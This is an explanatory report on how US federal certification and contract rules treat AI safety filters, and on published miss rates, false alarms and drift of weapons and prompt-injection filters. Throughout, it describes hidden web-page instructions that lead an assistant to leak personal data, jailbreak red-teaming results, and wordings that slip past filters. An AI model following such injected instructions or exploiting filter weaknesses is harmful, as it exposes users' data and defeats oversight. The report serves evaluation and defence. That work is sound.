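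Together, the two sets of rules cover the injection filter fairly well. It protects agency data, so it belongs in the security record, and if the use is high-impact, the agency has to test the whole system. The weapons filter can fall outside both sets of rules. A general office assistant that drafts letters and summarizes reports isn't used as the basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety, so OMB's minimum practices would not normally apply to it. If the model gives out a nerve agent recipe it learned in training, no federal data is compromised, so the security rules barely apply. An agency could follow both sets of rules and never learn the miss rate of the weapons filter, whose failure might do the most harm.

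## Who answers for the filter in an authorized AI service?

An agency that wants to know a filter's miss rate has to ask whoever runs the filter, which may not be the company that holds the FedRAMP certification. The seller of a benefits assistant might run its own filter, rely on one that a model developer runs, or leave the agency to add one. Who has to test, monitor and report on the filter differs in each case, and public documents give little detail. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was the first AI service that FedRAMP moved up its queue, has published very little about the filters covered by its certification, although it has published a good deal about the certification itself.

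### How ChatGPT got certified

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI services, as the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that month. FedRAMP (2025) agreed and set five criteria. To go to the front of the queue, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, automatic account set-up, role-based access and real-time analytics
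- keep customer data separate, and let nothing a model learned from it leave the customer's environment without permission
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's specific recommendation
- be for sale through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated government contracts
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria concerns a filter's accuracy, or even whether the service has a filter. They only decided who went first, so the omission would matter little if the 20x requirements covered filters, but those requirements don't mention filters either. In a letter to the program's board that FedRAMP (2025) published in December, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote that agencies need "the right kind of information" to assess AI services for their own uses, and that 20x would ensure they had it. A benefits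 office surely needs to know how often the injection filter fails, but it will get that figure only if the provider volunteers it.

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organizations, was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to finish certification at the Low level by early November 2025. Prioritization in effect spared the company from finding an agency sponsor, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Certification took longer than planned. In December, FedRAMP expected three prioritized services to finish in January, and planned to do the assessments itself for the first time instead of leaving them to an outside firm.

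FedRAMP's marketplace entry dates the certification from 9 January 2026 and now lists the service as class C. The certification type is "20x Pilot", which explains how Perplexity could later become the first company with a full class C certification. OpenAI (2026) announced the move to the Moderate level in April, for both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API for developers building on its models. The marketplace entry lists only one agency authorization. If that count is complete, only one authorizing official has formally accepted the risk of using the service, whatever its filters' miss rates are.

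The models inside the service have changed quickly. OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5 in April. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August the company had added its GPT-5.6 models under the existing certification, weeks after one of its advanced models played a part in an autonomous digital attack. In September, OpenAI and GSA agreed to waive licence fees and halve usage charges for eligible federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, so many more officials may come to rely on whatever filters the service has.

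The clearest public evidence of a filter is one line in OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, which lists a moderation method among the functions available to government developers. A developer sends text to this method, gets back scores for several categories of harm, and decides how their own software will use them. An agency that builds a benefits assistant on the API can therefore choose its own threshold for this filter or leave the filter out. The article gives no error rates or suggested thresholds, and it does not describe any filtering that OpenAI itself applies. Agencies can ask OpenAI for a package that covers the scope of the assessment and the division of responsibilities, which probably identifies who is responsible for the filter.

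### What falls within the certified scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Together these resources make up the "cloud service offering" that FedRAMP certifies. For Rev5 services, this scope replaces the traditional authorization boundary and its single diagram of every component and data flow, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). Already certified services have until their first independent assessment after 1 January 2027 to comply.

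A filter that reads an agency's prompts is plainly in scope. FedRAMP defines "handle" to include any possible action taken with information, such as receiving, reviewing or processing it. That covers both the weapons filter and the injection filter, though only the injection filter clearly protects security. An output filter that reads every reply will also handle federal customer data. The term means what the agency supplies, and although the model writes the replies, they constantly repeat and summarize what users typed or uploaded.

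Because the filter is in scope, its own security is open to assessment, but its miss rate is not. The provider must also document the information flows for everything in the offering. This is more useful to an agency, because the documentation should show whether retrieved web pages pass through the injection filter or only users' prompts do. Under FedRAMP's guidance, independent assessors are supposed to assess every applicable rule and test the provider's explanations through their own research, so they have grounds to ask about a path that bypasses the filter.

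FedRAMP calls anything that is not entirely inside the provider's assessed scope a "third-party information resource". If such a resource is likely to handle or affect federal customer data, the provider must document how and why it uses the resource, how it configures it, what it does to reduce the potential impact on the data, and what compensating controls it has. Schellman, an assessment firm, reads the duty to justify and compensate as applying to services without a FedRAMP certification. The rule itself does not exempt certified services, although they are presumably much easier to justify.

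### One filter in three places

Suppose the benefits assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions, the injection filter misses them, and the assistant leaks claimants' addresses. The table shows what each party must do, depending on who runs the filter. FedRAMP has not published a division of duties for filters, so the table is based on its general rules.

| | Provider runs the filter | Separate model developer runs it | Agency adds it |
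|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the certification | Inside the certified offering | Usually a third-party information resource | Outside the offering |
| Testing | Provider, with an independent assessor | Developer; the assessor checks the provider's account of it | Agency, as part of its own system |
| Monitoring | Provider | Developer, and the provider as far as it can see | Agency |
| Reporting the leak | Provider, to FedRAMP and its agency customers | Still the provider, which may first need the developer to tell it | Agency, and the provider too if data leaked from its service |

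When the provider runs the filter, the agency has one company to ask about it, even if the provider downloaded the classifier from another developer and runs it on its own servers. That developer may know more about the classifier's weaknesses, but it has no part in the service and may not know that the provider is using it.

The arrangement with a separate model developer is the weakest of the three for accountability, because the company that answers to FedRAMP may be unable to inspect the filter or change its threshold. The company can meet the documentation rule by describing the configuration, reasons and safeguards, without giving an error rate. Most of the protection may come from compensating controls, such as limits on which files the assistant may open. OpenAI's government version of ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, which may also help. A stored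 page can still contain hidden instructions, but a model that cannot open live pages has one fewer way to send data to an attacker.

A provider can cite the developer's own certification, if there is one, as long as it uses the version that FedRAMP certified. OpenAI, for example, requires government API customers to send every request to a designated address. A provider that sent claimants' prompts to the ordinary commercial address would be using OpenAI's models outside the certified service, and an agency might not realize this from the product's name.

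An agency that adds its own filter can set the threshold and measure errors on its own traffic. Its authorizing official must then treat the filter as part of the agency's system, with appropriate controls and an assessment. The assistant's FedRAMP package provides no evidence about the filter. FedRAMP also excludes software that a cloud provider delivers for installation on agency systems, unless the provider and agency share responsibility for running it, so buying an installable filter from a certified company does not by itself bring the filter under that company's certification. A filter on the agency's network inspects what users send and what the assistant returns. If the assistant fetches web pages inside the provider's service, the filter cannot check those pages for the hidden instructions and can only try to catch the leak in the reply.

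In all three cases, the agency may also have to notify FedRAMP. The draft agency rules of May 2026 require this if a provider's regular reports raise concerns serious enough that the agency might stop using the service. A 40 percent miss rate could well raise such concerns if it appeared in those reports.

### Settings that the customer controls

The provider and the agency often split responsibility for a single filter. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure content filters, for instance, let customers choose how strictly to filter different categories of harm, so the provider is responsible for the classifier and the agency for its settings. An agency could double the miss rate by raising the threshold for blocking, and everything in the provider's certification package would still be true.

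One remedy mentioned in Waterman's letter is the second 20x pilot's expectation that providers supply recommended secure configurations. A provider could include a recommended threshold in these, along with the error rates it measured at that setting. An official who chose a different threshold would then at least know the likely downside of the change.

A provider can also take the choice away from agencies. OpenAI does this for its command-line coding tool, although its aim there is to keep agencies within the supported government set-up. Agencies must install one exact version, use a government-specific configuration file without modification, and check that their own device-management software does not override it. Fixing a filter's threshold in the same way would make the provider's test results apply to every agency, but it would also impose one setting on agencies with good reasons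 to want different ones.

### Refusals as a breach of contract

Certification also leaves open whether the agency wants a particular filter at all. When a weapons filter blocks a defence scientist's legitimate question, the scientist sees a fault in a product the government paid for. In March 2026 GSA proposed contract terms that came close to this view.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have prevailed over the vendor's terms of service, and Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that it would override vendors' safety policies.

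GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor that had trained its model to refuse weapons questions could therefore have left the model alone. That exemption would not have covered a separate filter, because the vendor could stop the refusals by changing a threshold. The injection filter would have been easier to defend, because the same draft required reasonable technical safeguards for government data. It was less clear how the ban applied to false alarms. When a filter blocks a harmless prompt by mistake, the vendor's policy does not call for the refusal, but the user still gets no answer.

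But the draft also required vendors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a service change that weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use. The two requirements are consistent if GSA wanted the government to decide how strict the filter should be.

The background was a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a reported ultimatum that the company let the department use its model for "all lawful purposes", and an order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. By November, Anthropic was nevertheless among the companies seeking 20x certification.

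Both sides have a reasonable case. The law already limits what agencies may do, officials answer for breaking it, and a vendor rarely knows enough about an agency's work to judge whether a request is justified. On the other hand, a filter scores text, and text is poor evidence of who is asking. If someone steals an official's password or hijacks the assistant with hidden instructions, a model without a weapons filter will answer that person as readily as the official. A vendor might accept the government's right to ask and still not want to rely on every government account being secure. Better identity checks would narrow this disagreement, but they would not help much against hidden instructions, which arrive through a legitimate user's session.

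In June, GSA revised its draft AI contract clause so that it no longer barred refusals based on vendors' policies, the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also noted a retreat from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called some obligations unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, largely about other matters, such as the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

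The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA apply it before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not mention that the ban on refusals returned. The government keeps the right to suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension until the vendor resolved performance issues. An agency that objects to a vendor's filter can therefore suspend use of the model more easily than it can order the vendor to change the filter.

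The contract may be more useful than the certification for learning a filter's miss rate. It reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of the model for safety, among other things. In the March draft, these assessments covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would include its filters, and GSA could keep its test prompts secret. Secrecy stops a vendor from tuning a filter to the test, but it also makes a bad result hard to dispute.

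The final clause keeps the seven-day notice for material changes that weaken guardrails. Raising a filter's threshold enough to double its miss rate would probably qualify. If the filter's performance shifts without any change by the vendor, the clause probably doesn't apply.

The contract also extends further along the supply chain than FedRAMP, which deals with an uncertified model developer only through the provider's paperwork. The GSA clause requires the main contractor to pass its terms on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or operate a model processing government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must also supply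 guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the customer configures the model. A fair reading would include guidance on thresholds.

The government's right to test also covers "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Another term requires reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, considered the final wording much less open to political use than the earlier drafts, but thought it still left an official some room to coerce a vendor. A filter's settings would be an easy target for such pressure, since the vendor can change them in minutes without retraining.

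## How accurate are safety filters, and why does their accuracy shift?

OpenAI's public documents give no error rates for the moderation method it offers agencies, but Anthropic and several outside researchers have published figures for other filters. The published miss rates range from under 5 percent to over 90 percent, partly because some filters are better than others and partly because the tests differed in difficulty and in what counted as a miss. Nearly all the figures are for filters that look for harmful requests and replies, so they are more relevant to the weapons filter than to the injection filter.

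### Anthropic's weapons filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for replies, that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that uses less computing power and scores each reply together with the prompt that led to it. Anthropic built a separate nuclear filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons. The company announced it in August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) likened it to an email spam filter. FedScoop's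 *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts in the nuclear test.

| Filter | Test for misses | Result | Test for false alarms | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours, ten questions | No attack got all ten answers at even half an unrestricted model's detail | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | Higher than the next version |
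| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 5,681 automatically built jailbreak attempts | Under 5% succeeded, against 86% without the filters | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| 2026 successor | About 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability | A month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% flagged | 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead |
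| Nuclear filter | More than 300 synthetic prompts, harmful and benign | 5.2% missed | The same prompts | None | Not given |

The two main results from 2025 come from different filters. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but it refused too much ordinary traffic to be sold. The version with few false alarms was tested only against automated attacks and blocked a narrower range of content. When Anthropic used the same improved training to block the prototype's full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, the false alarm rate was about 1.74 percent.

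The "under 5 percent" is also a rate for the whole service, including the model. An attempt counted as a success only if the model gave a usefully harmful answer, and the model on its own already stopped 14 percent of attempts. Some prompts probably got past the filters but still failed, so the filters' own miss rate may be higher than 5 percent. The service can also fail when the filter works. One tester seemed to have beaten the prototype, but the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply after the filter flagged it, a fault that even a perfect classifier would not have prevented.

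The 2026 evidence is better in one respect, because the same system faced both the human testers and the live traffic. The 0.05 percent is roughly a ceiling on the false alarm rate, since it includes any harmful queries that the filter was right to flag. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not establish a miss rate, because testers send many prompts while developing an attack, and Anthropic counted a high-risk vulnerability only when an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from an earlier test of one component, which let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges.

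Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but the more than sevenfold difference is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the older figure was an increase in refused conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. Their own table gives 0.073 percent for a previous-generation system, which would make the improvement about a third. The compute figures also have different baselines, since the 23.7 percent is relative to the guarded model and the 3.5 percent is relative to the older filters. Multiplying the two suggests that the new filter adds less than 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model, but this estimate is rough because the models and the older filters were not the same in both papers.

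Anthropic also reports an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent for the nuclear filter, which is enough to calculate the share of test prompts that were harmful. The filter raised no false alarms, so its 3.8 percent error rate came entirely from misses. It missed 5.2 percent of harmful prompts, so if p is the harmful share, 0.052 × p = 0.038, and p is about 73 percent. A test of 300 prompts would have had only about 80 benign ones, too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. Real traffic, by contrast, is mostly benign, because conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and most of them are harmless.

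### Open filters on the same requests

Filters are easier to compare when one person runs them all on the same test. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared each in three wordings with the same intent: indirect, direct and blunt. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1 percent of 10,000 benign chats and kept it fixed. The four text filters come from Meta (Llama Guard 3), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). The miss rates below are calculated from Karne's flag rates, and the number of parameters roughly indicates running cost.

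| Filter | Parameters | Missed, indirect wording | Missed, direct | Missed, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 85% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 60% | 11% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 41% | 26% | 24% |

Even at the same false alarm rate, the filters rank differently depending on how requests are worded, and the one that performs best on indirect requests performs worst on blunt ones. A developer who tested only blunt requests could truthfully report a 1 percent miss rate for a filter that misses half or more of the same requests in milder language.

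Karne's main point is that a filter's miss does little harm if the model would refuse the request anyway. Gemma 4, the Google model in the main experiment, answered 12 of the 647 requests at least once in eight tries when the wording was blunt, and 340 when it was indirect. Llama Guard 3 missed 96 percent of those 340, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 45 percent. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86 percent of the requests that the model refused when the wording was blunt and answered when it was indirect. If a benchmark counts every request equally, much of a filter's score therefore comes from catching requests that the model would have refused anyway.

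Combining filters may not improve accuracy much. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs among the seven filters in Karne's main comparison, both filters missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. When Karne held each pair to a total false alarm rate of 1 percent and blocked whatever either filter flagged, no pair did better than the best single filter. Cunningham and colleagues had more success by averaging the scores of a text classifier and a test on the model's internal activations. They chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The two findings may well both be right, because Cunningham's classifiers specialized in weapons information and Karne's were general.

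The weakness seems to come partly from training. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on requests that the model answers rose from 24 to 89 percent.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 filters on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on 5,000 sets of model reasoning and final replies. They summarize each filter with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items that the filter catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision):

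F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scores on prompts ranged from 40 percent for the original Llama Guard to 91 percent for PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual filter. WildGuard scored 86 percent on prompts but only 60 percent on the reasoning that some models write before they reply. A provider that uses an input filter on this reasoning can't assume the filter will be as accurate as it is on prompts.

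F1 also depends on what share of the test prompts are harmful, so an agency can't apply a published score to its own traffic. In the benefits example, the filter catches 85 percent of the prompts it should block, and 63 percent of its flags are correct, which gives an F1 of 73 percent. Of the TRACE prompts, 57 percent are unsafe. With the same miss rate and false alarm rate, the filter would score about 92 percent there, because there would be fewer acceptable prompts for it to flag by mistake. The score also depends on the labels. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a majority vote of three large AI models, with people deciding the cases where the models gave no usable evidence, so a high score mostly means agreement with those models.

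Developers also make choices when they test competitors' filters. OpenAI supplies gpt-oss-safeguard without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a rival filter, compares the two using a policy that AprielGuard's developers wrote. Karne tested the same OpenAI filter with Meta's policy. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages the better mode's score on each benchmark. A customer has to choose one mode without knowing which will work better on future prompts.

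### Four causes of performance shift

Even a carefully measured miss rate can go out of date while the filter's own files stay the same. The mix of users and topics may change, attackers may adapt, or the provider may replace the model that the filter guards. The policy on what to block may also change before anyone edits or retrains the filter to match it.

A filter's overall miss rate depends on the mix of users and topics, because it is a weighted average of the miss rates for different kinds of harmful prompts. If a share w₁ of harmful prompts is of a kind the filter misses at rate m₁, a share w₂ is of a kind it misses at rate m₂, and so on, the overall miss rate is w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … By Karne's figures, Qwen3Guard would miss about 36 percent of harmful prompts on a service where half of them were direct and half indirect. If the indirect share rose to 80 percent, it would miss about 50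 percent, even though its miss rate for each kind had not changed.

Language has a large effect on this average. *SalamahBench* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard caught 89 percent of harmful replies in Arabic, Llama Guard 4 caught 23 percent, and PolyGuard caught only 7 percent. A version of PolyGuard scored best on the TRACE prompts, so if an agency chose it for that score and later began serving Arabic speakers, the filter might miss most harmful replies to them.

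The false alarm rate also changes with the mix of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats, but on Anthropic's real traffic the systems refused only 0.073 and 0.038 percent. The nuclear filter did worse when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. It flagged some harmless conversations about the news, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified the news conversations as harmless.

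An overall measure of change in the text can miss a shift that affects one group. In an experiment on comments collected over time, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that signals of identity-based harm changed while the overall measure stayed below its alarm level.

**The policy on what to block.** Suppose the benefits office decides that its filter should also stop requests for caseworkers' home addresses, and 50 arrive in the next week. The filter hasn't been updated for the new rule and blocks only 5 of them. Its misses rise from 30 of 200 prompts to 75 of 250, which doubles its miss rate from 15 to 30 percent. The filter still scores every prompt as it did before, but reviewers now count these requests as prompts it should block.

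If the provider then retrains the filter, the files do change, and the new error rates may be quite different. Anthropic's 0.38-point and 1.74 percent figures came from the same training method under two policies. Other filters read a written policy each time they run, so the provider can change their behavior by editing the policy. This is quicker than retraining, but it makes the exact wording important. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested AI models that judge an agent's conduct against a written policy, and reworded the policy in ways meant to keep its meaning. Depending on the model, 18 to 43 percent of the changed verdicts were on clear cases that should not have changed, though the paper treats these figures as upper bounds. In one case, moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy reversed a judge's unanimous verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies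 a similar test to image filters, using policy definitions that the filters did not see in training.

Adaptive attackers raise filters' miss rates well above benchmark figures. Expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, though the program's own testers had found none.

**The guarded model.** Anthropic's 2026 system screens all traffic by testing the guarded model's internal activations. A new model has different activations, so an unchanged filter can score the same prompt differently. Shire and Kim measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They set such filters to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, then replaced the guarded model. They tested 18 combinations of data and model update, using 16 publicly available updates. The false alarm rate at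 least doubled in ten combinations and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In the benefits example, that would mean blocking about 1,480 acceptable prompts a week instead of 98.

AUROC, the usual test of a classifier, would not have revealed the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts cross the threshold. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 combinations.

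The false alarm rate is fairly easy to restore. Shire and Kim did it by running a stored set of benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which required no new labels. The stored set needs protection, because tampering with 1 percent of it could leave the filter catching fewer than 2 percent of harmful prompts. The study assumes that a provider would replace the model and forget to reset the threshold. A company that makes both the model and the filter may be less likely to forget than one that builds a filter around another company's model.

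An input filter that processes only text gives the same scores whatever model it protects. Replacing the model still changes how much the filter's misses matter, because the new model may answer requests that the old one refused. An output filter scores the model's replies, so its error rates may change when the model is replaced. This matters to agencies in practice because OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 under one certification within months.

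### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even if nothing on this list changes, the same prompt can produce different results on different runs. This can happen even when a model's "temperature" is set to 0, which should prevent it by making the model always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies when researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

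The cause is the same rounding that can shift a filter's score. To save time, a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processors add numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. On an ordinary computer, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but they can decide between two words that are almost equally probable, and every later word depends on that choice. The same batch would give the same result again, but users can't see or control how many other people are using the service, so the variation looks random to them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

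Fixing the order of addition regardless of batch size made all 1,000 replies identical. This "batch-invariant" method is slower because the processors can no longer divide the work most efficiently for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose about 62 percent, from 26 to 42 seconds. The SGLang team later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). On larger models, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the method could cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74 percent. Its alternative, which pads each batch to a fixed size while the model writes its reply, handled 15 to 324 percent more requests than the batch-invariant method.

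These drawbacks may explain why providers have mostly reserved reproducible computation for debugging and verification, as *LLM-42* (2026) suggests. The fix is also incomplete, because Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, though using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones nearly removed the variation.

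Estimates of how often this affects safety decisions differ widely. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied only the batch conditions for three small models. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 percent of their safety decisions changed, but a manual review found that most of these apparent changes were only different phrasings of a refusal, and the corrected rate was about 0.16 percent. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on one server, 22 changed under ordinary settings and none changed with batch-invariant computation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that four somewhat larger models switched between refusing and answering at a much higher rate, 7.8 percent at temperature 0. AI models scored the replies in that study, and Kadadekar's manual review gives reason to suspect that some of the switches were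 scoring errors.

For a filter that produces a single numerical score, this variation matters only when the score is near the threshold, so it barely affects the overall miss rate. It affects filters that write out their reasoning before a verdict more, because a small difference early in the reasoning can grow. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two general-purpose OpenAI models as judges of other models' answers and found that they changed their verdicts 2.8 and 7.9 percent of the time at temperature 0. Karne ran gpt-oss-safeguard three times on each request and took the majority verdict, which makes the filter more stable but triples the computation.

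A reproducible output filter can still give different results for the same prompt, because the model generates a different reply each time. A deterministic filter would therefore not help an investigator who resends a prompt after a leak and gets a harmless answer. The investigator would also need a reproducible model or, more easily, a stored copy of the original reply and its score.

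## What can an assessor conclude from testing a filter?

A filter's measured error rates depend heavily on the test, but an assessor must still make an official finding about the filter, using NIST's method and meeting FedRAMP's evidence requirements.

### From a test to a finding

Under the current edition of SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), an assessor splits each control into determination statements and judges each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", according to a compliance site's summary (The Art of Service, *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*). SI-10, the input validation control, has essentially two statements: the organization has defined which inputs need a validity check, and the system checks them.

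The assessor can examine, interview and test. For the benefits assistant's injection filter, examining means reading the design documents, settings and logs. Interviewing means asking the engineers questions such as who can change the threshold and what happens when the filter times out. Testing means running the filter under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, the assessor should choose a method that suits the objective, not the one that is most convenient. An interview would therefore be poor evidence that a filter stops attacks.

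Testing an account lockout is simple. If the provider's record specifies a lockout after three wrong passwords, the assessor types three wrong passwords and checks whether the account locks. It is harder to state what a filter should do with 200 harmful prompts. Suppose it misses 30. If the filter is required to block all 200, the finding is "other than satisfied", but probably every filter on the market would fail a hard enough test of that kind. If it is only required to check every prompt, the finding is "satisfied", and would be the same if the filter had missed 150. The 15 percent miss rate affects the finding only if someone has set a limit, such as 10 percent on a specified set of prompts.

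That limit has to be set before the test. Otherwise, an assessor who already knows the result can determine the finding by choosing a limit of 10 percent or 20 percent.

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessments are meant to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. NIST (2021) cautioned against treating them as simple pass-or-fail exercises. An assessor can explain a finding at length, and so can still report the 15 percent to the authorizing official. "Other than satisfied" also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so it is the right finding when a provider has set a limit but has run too few tests to show that the filter meets it.

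FedRAMP sets no maximum miss rate for safety filters, although some biometric standards limit errors in matching faces or fingerprints. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a Rev5 provider to record the value of each parameter that a control leaves to the organization. SI-10's parameter is a list of inputs, so a provider would have to volunteer a limit on misses. FedRAMP seems unlikely to impose one because, according to Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), it has recently let providers define most of the values it used to assign. An agency may be freer to set a limit. On the agency path, the assessor and provider should ensure that both FedRAMP's and the sponsoring official's expectations are met. This could presumably be interpreted to let a benefits agency include a 10 percent limit on misses among its expectations. FedRAMP will stop taking new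 applications on that path in June 2027.

The Rev5 record also needs an implementation status for each control. "Partially Implemented" more naturally describes a filter that checks only some of the inputs than one that checks them all but misses some attacks. On that reading, a filter that checks every document and misses 15 percent of hidden instructions is fully implemented, while a perfect filter that checks only 85 percent of the documents is partially implemented, even though it might let through just as many attacks.

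### Evidence that it exists and evidence that it works

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a provider to give assessors evidence of both verification and validation. Verification confirms, through objective evidence, that the provider has fulfilled the specified practices. Validation confirms that the security capabilities suit their intended use and support the expected security outcomes. In FedRAMP's example of a firewall, the provider verifies that the blocking rules are in place, then validates that they block traffic, perhaps with figures on how much traffic the firewall blocked and how much it let through.

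Verification works much the same way for a safety filter, since its weights, threshold and place in the service are easy to check. Validation is harder, because counts of blocked and unblocked prompts are weak evidence. A firewall rule specifies exactly which traffic to block, so anyone can check each decision against it. The benefits filter blocked 268 of 10,000 prompts in a week and caught 170 of the 200 harmful ones. If it had blocked 268 prompts at random, it would have caught about five harmful ones, but the counts of blocked and unblocked prompts would have been the same. To validate the filter, the provider needs prompts that someone has labelled as harmful or acceptable.

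Assessors must also confirm that a measure has its "intended outcome". FedRAMP tells them to inspect the measure itself, including the code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents and screenshots. But the provider writes the description of the intended outcome. A filter that misses 60 percent of prompt injections achieves its purpose if the provider recorded that purpose as reducing prompt injection, but fails if the provider promised a miss rate under 10 percent. Providers therefore have an incentive to be vague. An assessor may advise a provider to be more precise, as long as doing so doesn't compromise the assessor's objectivity.

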